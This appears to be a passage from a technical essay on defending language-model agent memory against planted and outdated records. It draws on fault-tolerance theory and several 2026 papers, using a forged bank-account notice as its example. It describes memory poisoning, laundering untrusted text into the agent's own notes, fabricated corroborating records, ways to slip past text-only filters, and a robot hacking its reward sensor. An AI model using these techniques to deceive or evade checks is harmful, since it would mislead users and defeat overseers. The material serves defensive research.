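A contradiction can let more claims pass the test. The assumptions in a nogood cannot all be true, so the dishonest channels must include at least one channel from every nogood. A claim therefore passes if every set of channels that includes at least one from each nogood and each of the claim's environments has more than f members. In April the mailbox and the registry disagree. If only one channel is dishonest, it must be one of those two, so the agent can rely on anything the user has told it, even without a second source. Consistency checking is useful here because it narrows down which channel could be at fault. An adversary will therefore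 try to avoid contradictions, and dating the move to February avoided one with the January records.

An anchor can remove the need to count. If the agent may take the registry's accuracy in April as given, "the supplier uses A in April" holds in the empty environment. No set of channels can intersect the empty environment, so the claim passes for every f. But this requires both that the adversary can't write to the registry and that the entry is up to date.

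### What the proof takes for granted

The second condition is hard to meet when a language model draws the conclusions. If the model misreads a genuine invoice, the claim may be false even though every channel in the claim's environment is honest. The labels must also show the real origin of each record. If the agent summarises the five notes and files the summary as its own observation, B appears to have a second channel. This laundering gives the program a wrong label, which even a correct algorithm cannot repair.

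The value of f is another assumption that the store cannot confirm. If f = 1, a hijacked mailbox and an outdated registry together break the guarantee, even if the two faults are unrelated.

Finding the smallest set of channels that includes at least one from every environment is the hitting set problem, whose yes-or-no form is on Richard Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems. No known method is fast in every case. Labels can also become very long. If a conclusion needs ten facts, and each fact can come from either of two channels used for nothing else, the conclusion's label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. De Kleer still considered the system practical with a thousand assumptions, because problems that force it to consider every combination are hard to construct by accident.

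When f is small, an agent can avoid using the labels by removing each possible set of up to f channels in turn and checking whether the claim still follows from the rest. This gives the same answer as the basic test, because the claim survives exactly when at least one of its environments contains none of the removed channels. With 20 channels and f = 2, there are only 211 sets to try. The number of sets grows with the number of channels, not the number of notes per channel, though each check takes longer when there are more records. If an adversary can open new email accounts, the agent must not treat each one as a new channel.

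### Should an agent keep its reasons?

Philosophers have disagreed about whether rational agents need to keep track of reasons, and Doyle's 1992 paper describes the two positions. On the foundations approach, an agent should hold a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason to. On the coherence approach, which AGM exemplifies, the agent keeps a belief, whatever its origin, for as long as it fits its other beliefs, and gives up as little as possible when something changes.

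Gilbert Harman defended the coherence approach in *Change in View* (1986), partly because people seldom remember why they believe things and can go on believing something after its only support has been discredited. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false feedback on how well they had done. The experimenters then explained that the feedback had nothing to do with performance. People who had received good scores still rated their ability higher than people who had received bad ones.

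Harman thought it could be reasonable to keep a belief after forgetting the reasons for it. In his view, people should give up a belief when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good. That may be sensible for people, who can't store everything. But when the company discovers the fraud in June, an agent that hasn't recorded its reasons can't tell which of its beliefs the discovery undermines. It would be in the same position as the people in the experiment, except that they knew which feedback was false.

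Gärdenfors (2011) also argued for coherence in *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990. According to Doyle, Gärdenfors objected that keeping reasons takes too many resources and is psychologically unrealistic, and that epistemic entrenchment makes it unnecessary because one can sometimes work out the reasons from the entrenchment ranking. Doyle replied that a ranking rich enough to recover the reasons must take at least as many resources to update as the reasons themselves. Almeida and Casals observed that AGM revision is itself intractable in the worst case.

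Harman also complained that the foundations approach makes people give up too many beliefs. Doyle answered that his program is also designed to change as little as possible, and that its backtracking procedure does something close to computing an entrenchment ranking. He concluded that the two approaches differ less than their supporters had thought. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent.

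The equivalence doesn't help an agent that has already discarded its reasons, because it would need a ranking that contains the same information as those reasons. Suppose a claim from the user and a claim from the mailbox have the same rank. If the company then discovers that the mailbox is compromised, the agent can't tell from the ranking which claim to drop. This seems a strong reason for an agent that may have been deceived to store the channel with every claim.

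### Recording dependencies in language-model memory

Several systems from 2026 add this kind of tracking to language-model agents. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software and other objects and remember which ones passed verification, so they don't have to check them again. In one simulated history, a library passes partly because it uses a model signed with a valid key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The memory still contains the passing verdict, and neither the request nor the verdict mentions the key.

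In the Tether system, the language model that writes the memory also lists the exact versions each verdict depends on. Before showing the agent a passing verdict, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed, or the store mentions a newer version of it, the program shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The agent never sees the links, and withdrawing a verdict doesn't require a call to the language model.

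The main experiment covered 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object. The table shows how often the agent published an object when there was a failure further up the chain, and the average number of checks per object it considered.

| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
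| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw every earlier verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| No memory, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems for agents. A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent did not rely on them and rechecked most objects. In a related test where the agent was told to rely on memory, it published 37% of the objects that had an upstream failure when using A-Mem and 26% when using Graphiti.

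Showing the model more records did not make up for the lack of links. When the models that wrote and read the memory of separate facts could both see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of these objects. The model had all the relevant records in view but often failed to connect them. This is discouraging for a consistency check that asks a model to look over the store.

The overhead that worried Gärdenfors was small in Tether. The links took up 11% of its store and raised the number of tokens used to write the memory by 21%. Following them took 0.07 milliseconds per request.

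Tether works only as well as the links it records. When the user stated the dependencies two sessions after the verdicts, the share of objects with an upstream failure that the agent still published rose to 22%. In the experiment that varied this timing, the agent published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, the share was 30% even though the dependencies arrived with the verdicts, because the model missed some links and did not record some failures.

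The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published none of the affected downstream objects with Tether and 62% of them without links. When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, both versions published about two thirds of the objects the advisory covered directly.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four states instead of "in" and "out". Suppose an agent has recommended restaurants in Sydney and the user moves to San Francisco. The old address becomes superseded, claims based on it need verification, and decisions based on those claims become historical. Everything else stays active. PACMI keeps the old text, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. A rival method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly.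 A company investigating a fraud would also need those older records.

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, errors on the 100 questions designed to test it rose from 3 to 50. When PACMI did not propagate changes along links, total errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six earlier memories, and the agent could see up to five records at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence even without propagation. The researchers also supplied the links, so PACMI did not have to identify them, which Tether sometimes failed to do.

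*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for deciding which old memories an agent may still act on when it rejoins a team after its colleagues have changed the plans. When a change made a memory obsolete without mentioning it, TRACE scored 52% with one model, against 30% for the best of the simpler methods in the main comparison. In a smaller test, a system called CUPMem scored 81% against TRACE's 59%, but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE requires records to carry a receipt from their source, but the receipt doesn't show that the source was right, so a forged notice with a genuine receipt from the mailbox would meet the requirement.

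### Stale facts and planted ones

These experiments tested outdated facts and, in TRACE's case, errors that spread between agents. None included an adversary who plants memories. In the opening example, which comes from the Tether experiments, the memory that failed held only records that had been accurate when written.

False links should mostly cause Tether to run extra checks, because following links can turn a passing verdict into an unsettled one but never the reverse. When the researchers added random false links, unsafe publication stayed at about 0.3%, while the number of checks on unaffected objects doubled at the highest rate they tried. An attacker could choose targets more effectively than at random. Tether withdraws a verdict whenever anything in the store mentions a newer version of something the verdict depends on, so one planted sentence about a nonexistent version of a widely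 used key could force the agent to check everything signed with that key every time, even after earlier checks had passed.

An adversary who wants a bad package published would more likely try to keep a link out of the store. The language model extracts links from material that users paste into the chat, such as build logs. Someone who controls a log can omit a dependency, or mention it in a later session, when the model often missed it in the experiments.

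PACMI could make matters worse in the supplier case because it treats new evidence as grounds for replacing old records. If it classified the March notice as an update, it would mark account A as superseded and downgrade the claims and decisions that depended on A. The forged notice would remain active, and the agent would see it as current information when the payment came due.

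## How many honest sources a guarantee needs

A forged notice can mislead a system like PACMI because its text may be indistinguishable from that of a genuine one. Reading the text more carefully doesn't solve this problem, and a short symmetry argument shows the limit on how well any such reading can do.

### Two worlds with the same memory

Suppose a memory store holds two coherent clusters of records, one implying that the supplier uses account A and the other that it uses account B. In the first world, honest sources wrote the records for A and an adversary planted the records for B. In the second, the roles are reversed, but the store contains exactly the same text.

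Take any rule that uses only the contents of the store, even a randomized one. Let x be the probability that it chooses A and y the probability that it chooses B. Since it may also choose neither, x + y ≤ 1. The contents are identical in the two worlds, so x and y are too. The rule is right with probability x in the first world and y in the second, and these cannot both be more than one half.

Letting the rule decline to choose makes it safer but no more useful. Its chance of being right in the first world equals its chance of being wrong in the second, and vice versa. So if it is wrong at most 1% of the time in each world, it is also right at most 1% of the time in each.

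The isolation objection led to a similar pair of histories, but the swap also covers randomized rules and quantifies the failure. The swap requires no assumption about how common each world is. An agent that knows one world is rare can do well on average, but a guarantee has to hold in both.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, when a fault or an attacker may alter the rewards they observe. For every world with true rewards r, there is another with true rewards 1 − r where corruption makes the observed rewards the same. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew which world it was in. If the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

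### What breaks the symmetry

The agent needs a fact that rules out one of the two worlds. An anchor can supply it, as the registry lookup does if the entry is up to date.

A limit on the adversary can also provide a guarantee. If the adversary can plant at most four records, any cluster of five must contain an honest one. No such limit holds for the mailbox. The fault bound f is more realistic, but to use it, the agent must know which channel each record came through.

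Knowing which channel each report came from isn't enough without a limit on how many channels can be dishonest. If two channels report A and two report B, either pair could be the dishonest one, so the earlier swap argument still applies when the reports are labeled by channel.

### Counting to f + 1 and 2f + 1

Suppose at most f channels are dishonest, every honest channel reports the truth, and the agent knows which channel sent each report. If f + 1 different channels report the same value, at least one of them is honest, so the value is true. This is the simplest case of the test based on de Kleer's labels, where each environment contains one channel.

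The agent might never receive f + 1 matching reports. But if 2f + 1 channels report and at most f are dishonest, at least f + 1 will give the true value, and a false value can get at most f reports. With only 2f channels the guarantee fails, because f could report A and the other f could report B, so neither value would have f + 1 reports.

In April, with f = 1, each account had one report and needed two, so the agent had to telephone the supplier. If up to s honest channels may return no report, the agent needs 2f + s + 1 channels, so that at least f + 1 honest ones still report. A channel that gives an out-of-date report still counts towards f.

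### Keeping the sources apart

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows the importance of channel labels, which identify the source of each example, for programs that learn to classify examples. Each of N sources supplies m examples drawn from the same distribution, and an adversary then replaces all the examples from a fraction α of the sources. If α is below one half, a program that keeps the sources separate can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate as m grows. The proof requires that a large honest sample gives a reliable estimate of the error rate of every classifier the program might choose.

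The method checks sources for consistency with each other. It defines the distance between two sources as the largest difference between any classifier's error rates on them. It keeps only the sources that are close to at least half of the others, and learns from those. Each source it keeps must be close to at least one honest source, so a dishonest source that passes does little harm.

If the program merges all the examples first, it loses this guarantee. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for some distributions, the adversary then has a more than 5% chance of pushing the error rate above α/(8(1 − α)), however many examples there are and even though a perfect classifier exists. With a third of the sources corrupted, this threshold is just over 6%.

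Adding sources without getting more from each one doesn't solve the problem either, because the adversary can still cause an error rate above α/(8m) with the same probability. An agent that hears from a thousand sources once each has little basis for judging any of them.

The result also assumes that honest sources resemble one another. A registry and a mailbox mostly contain different kinds of facts, so a company would have to set up several channels that cover the same questions before an agent could compare them this way.

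### Rewards observed from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues prove a cross-checking theorem that requires the same number of sources. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the state corrupts the reward signal, the agent has nothing to check that signal against. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. With what they call decoupled feedback, the robot can learn about the shower's reward while it is somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen.

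The theorem assumes that the designers have made a certain set of states safe, though this set may be empty. At most q of the other states are corrupt. Every state that isn't corrupt gives either the true reward of another state or no information about it, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Under these conditions, some way of exploring will teach the agent the whole true reward function in finite expected time, provided that for each state either

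- the agent can observe its reward from at least one safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

A safe state is an anchor, and the "more than 2q" requirement is the same as the 2f + 1 count, with q in place of f. In the proof, the agent either trusts the safe state or takes a majority vote.

Fewer observers can be enough when they happen to agree. In one example with two states, at most one of them corrupt, both report that the first state has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. Any other reward function would mean both states were corrupt, so the agent can accept this one. If each state had reported the same value but only for itself, the agent could have ruled out only one of the four possible reward functions.

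An agent that knows rewards may be corrupt still faces this problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer which states to distrust. They construct environments without cross-checks in which this agent does almost as badly as possible, for nearly every choice of prior probabilities. The agent eventually settles on the state that looks best given its observations, but that state is the worst in another environment that produces the same observations.

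The guarantee can take a very long time to take effect. The proof assumes the agent moves at random and bounds the expected time by 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored deliberately should need far fewer.

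### Sources that vouch for one another

Sometimes only one channel covers a question, and the agent has to judge that channel by other channels' reports about it. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, study networks whose members report on their neighbours. Truthful members correctly report whether each neighbour is truthful or corrupt, while corrupt members can report anything and coordinate with each other. If no more than half of the members are truthful, a swap like the one above proves that nobody can identify even one truthful member with certainty.

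A puzzle that Alon and colleagues describe shows how mutual tests can identify the working machines in a factory when they are a majority. The factory has 100 machines, and exactly 51 of them work properly. Every machine tests every other, and two machines are linked if each passes the other. The working machines are all linked to one another and to no faulty machine, because a working machine would fail a faulty one. They therefore form a separate group of 51, while the faulty machines can form a group of at most 49.

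A guarantee doesn't require testing every pair. Alon and colleagues prove that a bare majority of truthful members is enough to classify almost everyone in some networks where each member has a limited number of neighbours. The network has to be a good expander, which roughly means that every small group has many neighbours outside it. Their method can take exponential time if the majority is very slim, but with a slightly larger majority it takes time proportional to the size of the network.

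In a badly connected network, even a huge honest majority may not help. Suppose that 100 sources exchange reports only with one central service, and that the agent knows that 99 of these 101 members are truthful and two are corrupt. Every source calls the service corrupt, and the service calls every source corrupt. The service must be corrupt, because if it were truthful, all 100 sources would be corrupt. But the other corrupt member could be any of the sources, so the agent can't be certain that any particular source is truthful. It might still reasonably trust one as probably truthful, but it would have no guarantee.

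### Why agreement takes 3f + 1

So far a single agent has been collecting reports. A company may instead run several agents with separate memory stores and want them all to pay the same account. This is harder because a dishonest source can tell different agents different things, and a dishonest agent can lie about what it heard.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. The commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. Messages arrive unaltered and the recipient knows who sent them, but they carry no signature, so a lieutenant can misreport what the commander told him.

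Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell these cases apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things in the second case.

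The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating f of them. One traitor among the three would then control at most f simulated generals, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

A simple method works for four generals, one of whom is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each have at least two correct values. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they make the same choice. A more elaborate version works for f traitors among 3f + 1 generals.

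The count is higher than 2f + 1 because the participants have to agree with one another as well as learn what a loyal commander ordered. Lamport and colleagues show that 2f + 1 routes are enough for the second task alone. Even if the order has to pass through other generals, the recipient can recover it by taking the majority version, provided the routes share no intermediary.

### What signatures add

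Unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 participants. If a treacherous commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the two lieutenants can show each other what they received. Both see two conflicting orders with his signature, know that he is a traitor, and follow the same default order. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for signed messages handles any number f of traitors, though the problem is trivial with fewer than f + 2 generals.

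A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed message can still be false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their methods can only ensure that all the working processors use the same values. For important inputs, they recommend using several separate devices.

In the supplier case, the adversary can sign anything that the mailbox can sign. If the company's agents run a perfect agreement protocol on the mailbox's notes, they will all agree to pay B. Copying the memory store onto 3f + 1 machines can protect the notes from tampering by up to f of those machines, but the notes were already false when they arrived.

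### Cheap identities

All these counts assume that the adversary can't create new channels, but on an open network it often can. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers systems in which participants know one another only by identities, such as accounts or cryptographic keys. In a Sybil attack, one participant presents many identities. If an agent accepts any claim that f + 1 email addresses support, the adversary can open f + 1 addresses. Requiring a majority of addresses doesn't help, because the adversary can open enough to become the majority.

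An agent could require every identity to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can still present a hundred identities. Unless the agent sets all the puzzles at the same time, the attacker can solve them one after another and present as many identities as it likes.

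The agent might instead accept a newcomer when q accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker with q accepted identities can then use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. An agent has the same weakness if it trusts a new source because its memory contains favorable records about that source.

An attacker with ordinary resources can also obtain many identities if honest participants check newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants, and any ten of them can vouch for an identity. The attacker can satisfy ten participants as one identity, the next ten as another, and so on until it has 100. As Douceur points out, if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities and each attacker can obtain g identities, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of attackers. With g = 100, a system that can tolerate one third of its identities being false could tolerate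 only about one attacker in 300 participants.

Douceur concludes that without a trusted authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, such an authority needs, in practice, a manual or in-person process to ensure that each person has only one identity, and it must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

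The task is easier if a company's agent relies on only a few important channels, such as the registry, the user's login and a confirmed telephone number. Engineers can list these by hand and treat everyone else as a single channel, however many addresses they use. That channel should count towards f from the start, since some of the people who can write to it are certainly dishonest.

### When most sources are dishonest

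When only a minority of channels are honest, no rule can guarantee finding the true value, but the agent can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose ten channels each report a value and at least three of them are honest. The true value then has at least three reports, and at most three different values can have that many. If the agent lists every value with at least three reports, the true one is certain to be on the list. More generally, if at least a fraction α of the channels is honest, the list needs at most 1/α entries.

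Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study this kind of answer for statistical estimates and call it list-decodable learning. A fraction α of the data is honest and the rest can be anything. The algorithm may output up to m answers, and it succeeds if at least one is within an error ε of the truth. Once α falls to ½, no algorithm can guarantee an accurate single answer, because the false data could be an exact copy of the honest data shifted a long way to one side. But a short list can still include an estimate of the honest average with an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data.

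This works because false data can't both blend in and do great damage. False data that resemble the honest data move the estimate only slightly. False data that would move it far form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can list as its own entry. A coherent cluster can therefore add a false entry to the list without displacing the correct one.

In April the list contains A and B. The agent can't pay based on this list, but it can act on anything both possibilities imply, and it can show the user both accounts and where each came from.

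The agent can then use a little verified data to choose between the candidates. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and expect about log m verified data points to be enough for m candidates. To see why so few are enough, suppose each verified fact has an even chance of ruling out any given false candidate. After k independent facts, about m/2ᵏ false candidates remain on average. For a thousand candidates, 17 facts bring that average below 0.01. In the supplier case, one fact is enough if it is the current account number.

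The relationship also works in reverse. Suppose that k verified points would be enough to learn the answer, but the agent has none. It can draw groups of k points from the untrusted data and work out an answer from each group. If it draws on the order of (1/α)ᵏ groups, at least one should contain only honest points, so the list of answers is likely to include a good one. Without verified data, however, the agent has no way to choose among them.

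The first algorithms produced short lists of rather rough estimates. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, work out how long the list must be for an accurate one. They assume that the honest data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The shortest list that is sure to contain an estimate within ε of the true average has length

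L = exp(c · log²(1/α) / ε²)

where upper and lower bounds on L agree except for the value of the constant c. The length does not depend on how many quantities the agent is estimating at once. To choose from the list, their method needs a number of verified points proportional to (log L)/ε², which grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many verified points, and the list becomes the fourth power of its former length.

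### When the adversary can edit the memory itself

An agent that counts channels relies on its own record of who reported what. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask what happens if the environment can rewrite that record. Their agents have unlimited computing power and a memory meant to hold every past action and observation, but the environment decides at each step what the memory contains.

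The agent can detect some forgeries if it always acts the same way in the same circumstances, because it can then work out from the recorded observations what it would have done at each step. If a recorded action differs from the calculated one, the history is false. For example, an agent that never changes a payee without consulting the registry can tell that a recorded change with no lookup before it is forged. This check compares the records with the agent's own program, which the adversary in this model can't alter.

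A forger who can predict the agent's actions will pass the check. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the memory grow for N steps, deletes the last N/2 steps, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, but the number of alterations grows in proportion to time.

A reliable clock would reveal missing steps, so Orseau and Ring next consider forged histories of the right length. Their arguments here fall short of full proofs. Agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions settle into predictable behaviour in some environments, which could then replace their histories infinitely often without being caught. An agent that seeks knowledge should stay unpredictable, so an environment could alter its history only a finite number of times before a recorded action exposed the forgery. They acknowledge a gap in this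 last argument, since someone might be able to turn a genuine history into a convincing false one without predicting the agent.

Encrypting the memory works only if the environment lets the agent write to its memory. Orseau and Ring prove that in some environments that alter memory, an agent that acts at random does better than any deterministic agent. But such an agent can't verify its past by recalculating its actions, and they leave open how it could check its history instead.

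Orseau and Ring also try to design an agent that knows its memory may be false. The agent would have to estimate how likely each possible environment is to have produced its current memory, without knowing how much time has passed or what it did before. This is close to Russell's problem of the five-minute-old world, and they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities. A company can avoid assigning them by keeping a log of reports and their channels somewhere the adversary can't write.

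## Proofs about the memory of language-model agents

Keeping a log that the adversary can't write to is harder with a language-model agent, because the model rewrites its own notes and may save an outsider's text as its own. Three papers from 2026 prove guarantees for such agents. Each guarantee relies on the system storing a signature, a label for the record's origin, or a user's approval alongside the text.

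### Filters that read only the text

In June 2026 Sharma published a theorem about filters that decide which records an agent sees when it retrieves memories. Such a filter is a deterministic function f(m, q) of a record's text m and a query q, and it returns 1 to include the record or 0 to leave it out. According to the theorem, every such filter admits some harmful record. None can therefore give a worst-case certificate, meaning a limit below 100%, valid against every attacker, on the chance of a malicious answer.

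The proof assumes that for any query and any similarity threshold, there is some fluent text whose embedding is similar enough to the query's to meet the threshold. The adversary writes on-topic text, adds a short false claim, and makes the entry long enough that the claim barely changes the entry's embedding, so the entry passes the filter.

That last step works only for filters that test whether a record is relevant enough. A filter that rejects every record is also a deterministic function of the text, as is one that admits only texts approved in advance. Neither would admit the adversary's entry, so the theorem is false as stated.

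The proof works without embeddings if we assume instead that the filter is useful, meaning that it admits an honest supplier's notice of a move to account B. A forger can send the same words, and the filter must admit those too. This applies the earlier argument about two worlds with the same memory to a single record. It covers only falsehoods that the filter would admit if they were true, including a change of bank account.

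The theorem also doesn't cover consistency checks, because f evaluates each record separately and a consistency check compares a record with others. The two-worlds argument does cover these checks.

The theorem describes the filters people commonly build. Sharma combined a keyword blacklist, a test for unusual wording and a detector for out-of-place content, then wrote false company policies to get past them. The attack succeeded in all 15 scenarios.

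### Signatures and random samples

Sharma's own defence, SMSR, has two parts. When an entry arrives by the proper route, a server uses a secret key to compute a tag from the entry's text, session and time. The agent ignores any entry without a valid tag. Someone who can insert entries into the database but doesn't have the key has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of guessing a valid tag. In tests, tags reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

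Tags don't help when the server signs the attacker's entries. In the supplier case, the agent itself saves the five March notes, so all five get valid tags. The other part of SMSR is meant for this situation. The agent retrieves the m most relevant signed entries, draws k of them at random and answers from those alone. It does this n times. A second language model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

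Suppose that t of the m entries are planted, and write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k entries from m. The chance that a sample contains no planted entry is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

Most of the answers can be malicious only if most of the samples contain a planted entry. The chance of a malicious majority is therefore at most

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2

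With m = 20, k = 5 and n = 5, a single planted entry has a one-in-four chance of being in each sample, and the limit δ is 10.4%. In 450 trials with these settings, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The limit rises to 40.2% for two planted entries and 68.4% for three. For the five March notes it is 94.7%, and the pool would need at least 93 entries to bring it below 10%. The agent could fill the pool with records about other things, but most samples would then contain nothing true about the account either.

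Each limit applies to one question. If the agent looks up an account every month and the attack succeeds 10.4% of the time, the chance of at least one malicious answer in a year is 73%.

The proof also differs from the published algorithm, because it bounds the chance of a malicious majority while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. If two answers are malicious, one is correct and two are neither, the result depends on how the program breaks ties. If ties went to the adversary, the worst case for one planted entry would be 36.7%. A designer could restore the proved bound by returning nothing unless one label has a majority.

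The assumption about the judge is more serious. If the judge labels a malicious answer as correct, the system may return that answer even though only one sample contained a planted entry. The vote would be unnecessary if the judge could always recognise a malicious answer. Sharma found that two Claude models gave the same verdict on 97.6% of 84 answers, but two models from one company could make the same mistakes, and no person labelled the answers.

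Rewarding consistency by counting identical answers, instead of using a judge, helped the adversary. A planted claim tends to produce the same wording each time, while an agent with no relevant record says so in many different ways. A few identical malicious answers can therefore outnumber any single honest wording. In one run of the 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the system counted identical wording and 13% when it counted the judge's labels for the same answers.

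SMSR limits malicious answers but leaves the planted entries in the store. It protects a payment only if the agent gets the account number through this procedure. An attacker who takes over the signing service can tag any number of entries, so no value of t would be safe to assume. Sharma suggests replacing the key at least weekly to shorten such an attack, but each new key invalidates every earlier memory, so by April the agent would have lost its January records.

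### Laundering an untrusted origin

Louck, also in June 2026, asks which records may cause an action, rather than judging their text. A monitor outside the language model labels each record by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. A defence D gives each record x a level of trust, D(x). D is malleable if the adversary can launder a record by applying a transformation τ that makes D(τ(x)) higher than D(x) without the consent of anyone the defence trusts.

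Language-model agents allow three such transformations. The agent may summarise an outside page and save the summary as its own note. A trusted tool may return text that the attacker supplied. The attacker may also plant a coherent cluster of entries that appear to corroborate one another.

The three theorems use the security condition described earlier, under which an untrusted record can't cause a consequential action without independent trusted corroboration or fresh authorisation from the user. Corroboration must now come from at least two principals, which are identities such as a registry or a bank.

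- T1 states that the condition can fail if the defence decides from a record's text, or from a derivation link that rewriting the text can break.
- T2 states that it can also fail if the monitor doesn't fix each record's origin when the agent writes it.
- T3 states that it always holds if authority depends on that fixed origin and the agent follows the rule about principals and fresh authorisation.

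Louck checked these claims on a small model of an agent, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two principals. A program called TLC explored every state the model could reach. For T1 it found a three-step violation, in which the agent stores an untrusted record, paraphrases it and acts on it. For T3 it found no violation in the 3,270 reachable states.

To extend T3 to larger memories, Louck used an inductive invariant, which is a condition that includes security and that no single step can break. If it holds at the start, it always holds. TLC confirmed that every step in the small model preserves it. Louck argued the rest by hand. Paraphrasing changes only text that the rule does not use, and the agent can act only when the security condition is met, so the number of slots and sessions should make no difference. This argument seems right for such a simple model,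 but a program has checked only the small version.

The two negative theorems prove less than their wording suggests. A rule that refuses every action also counts as deciding from text, yet it never violates the condition. TLC found only that the particular rules Louck programmed can fail. Similarly, T2 shows that this design needs origin labels, not that every secure design does.

### Two principals or a fresh authorisation

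Before a payment, the monitor checks whether any record the agent retrieved that supports the chosen payee is untrusted. If none is, it allows the payment. Otherwise, either two independent trusted principals must confirm the payee or the user must authorise the payment. The user's authorisation works once and covers only that tool, payee and amount. Two principals count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared data source.

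Records also inherit labels from their sources. A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, and so is a tool's output if any of its inputs was. In the supplier case, all five notes are untrusted, along with anything the agent derives from them. The registry doesn't confirm B, so the agent can't pay B without asking the user, however many notes it has.

Louck compared this rule with other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead, and how each defence treated legitimate actions that relied on outside information.

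| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, average of three kinds | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions taken without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
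| Origin labels and two principals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With manufactured corroboration alone, undefended agents took the attacker's action in 61% of trials. The rate was 33% with GPT-4o mini, 58% with Llama 4 Maverick and 67% with each of the other six models. Origin labels stopped all 192 attempts. Trust scores didn't help, because Louck's version accepts a value once two records contain it. Derivation links withstood this attack because each planted record was still linked to its untrusted source, but they failed when the agent summarised a record or a trusted tool repeated it. So coherent records alone did not defeat a system that tracked where they came from, and the attacker also had to hide their origin.

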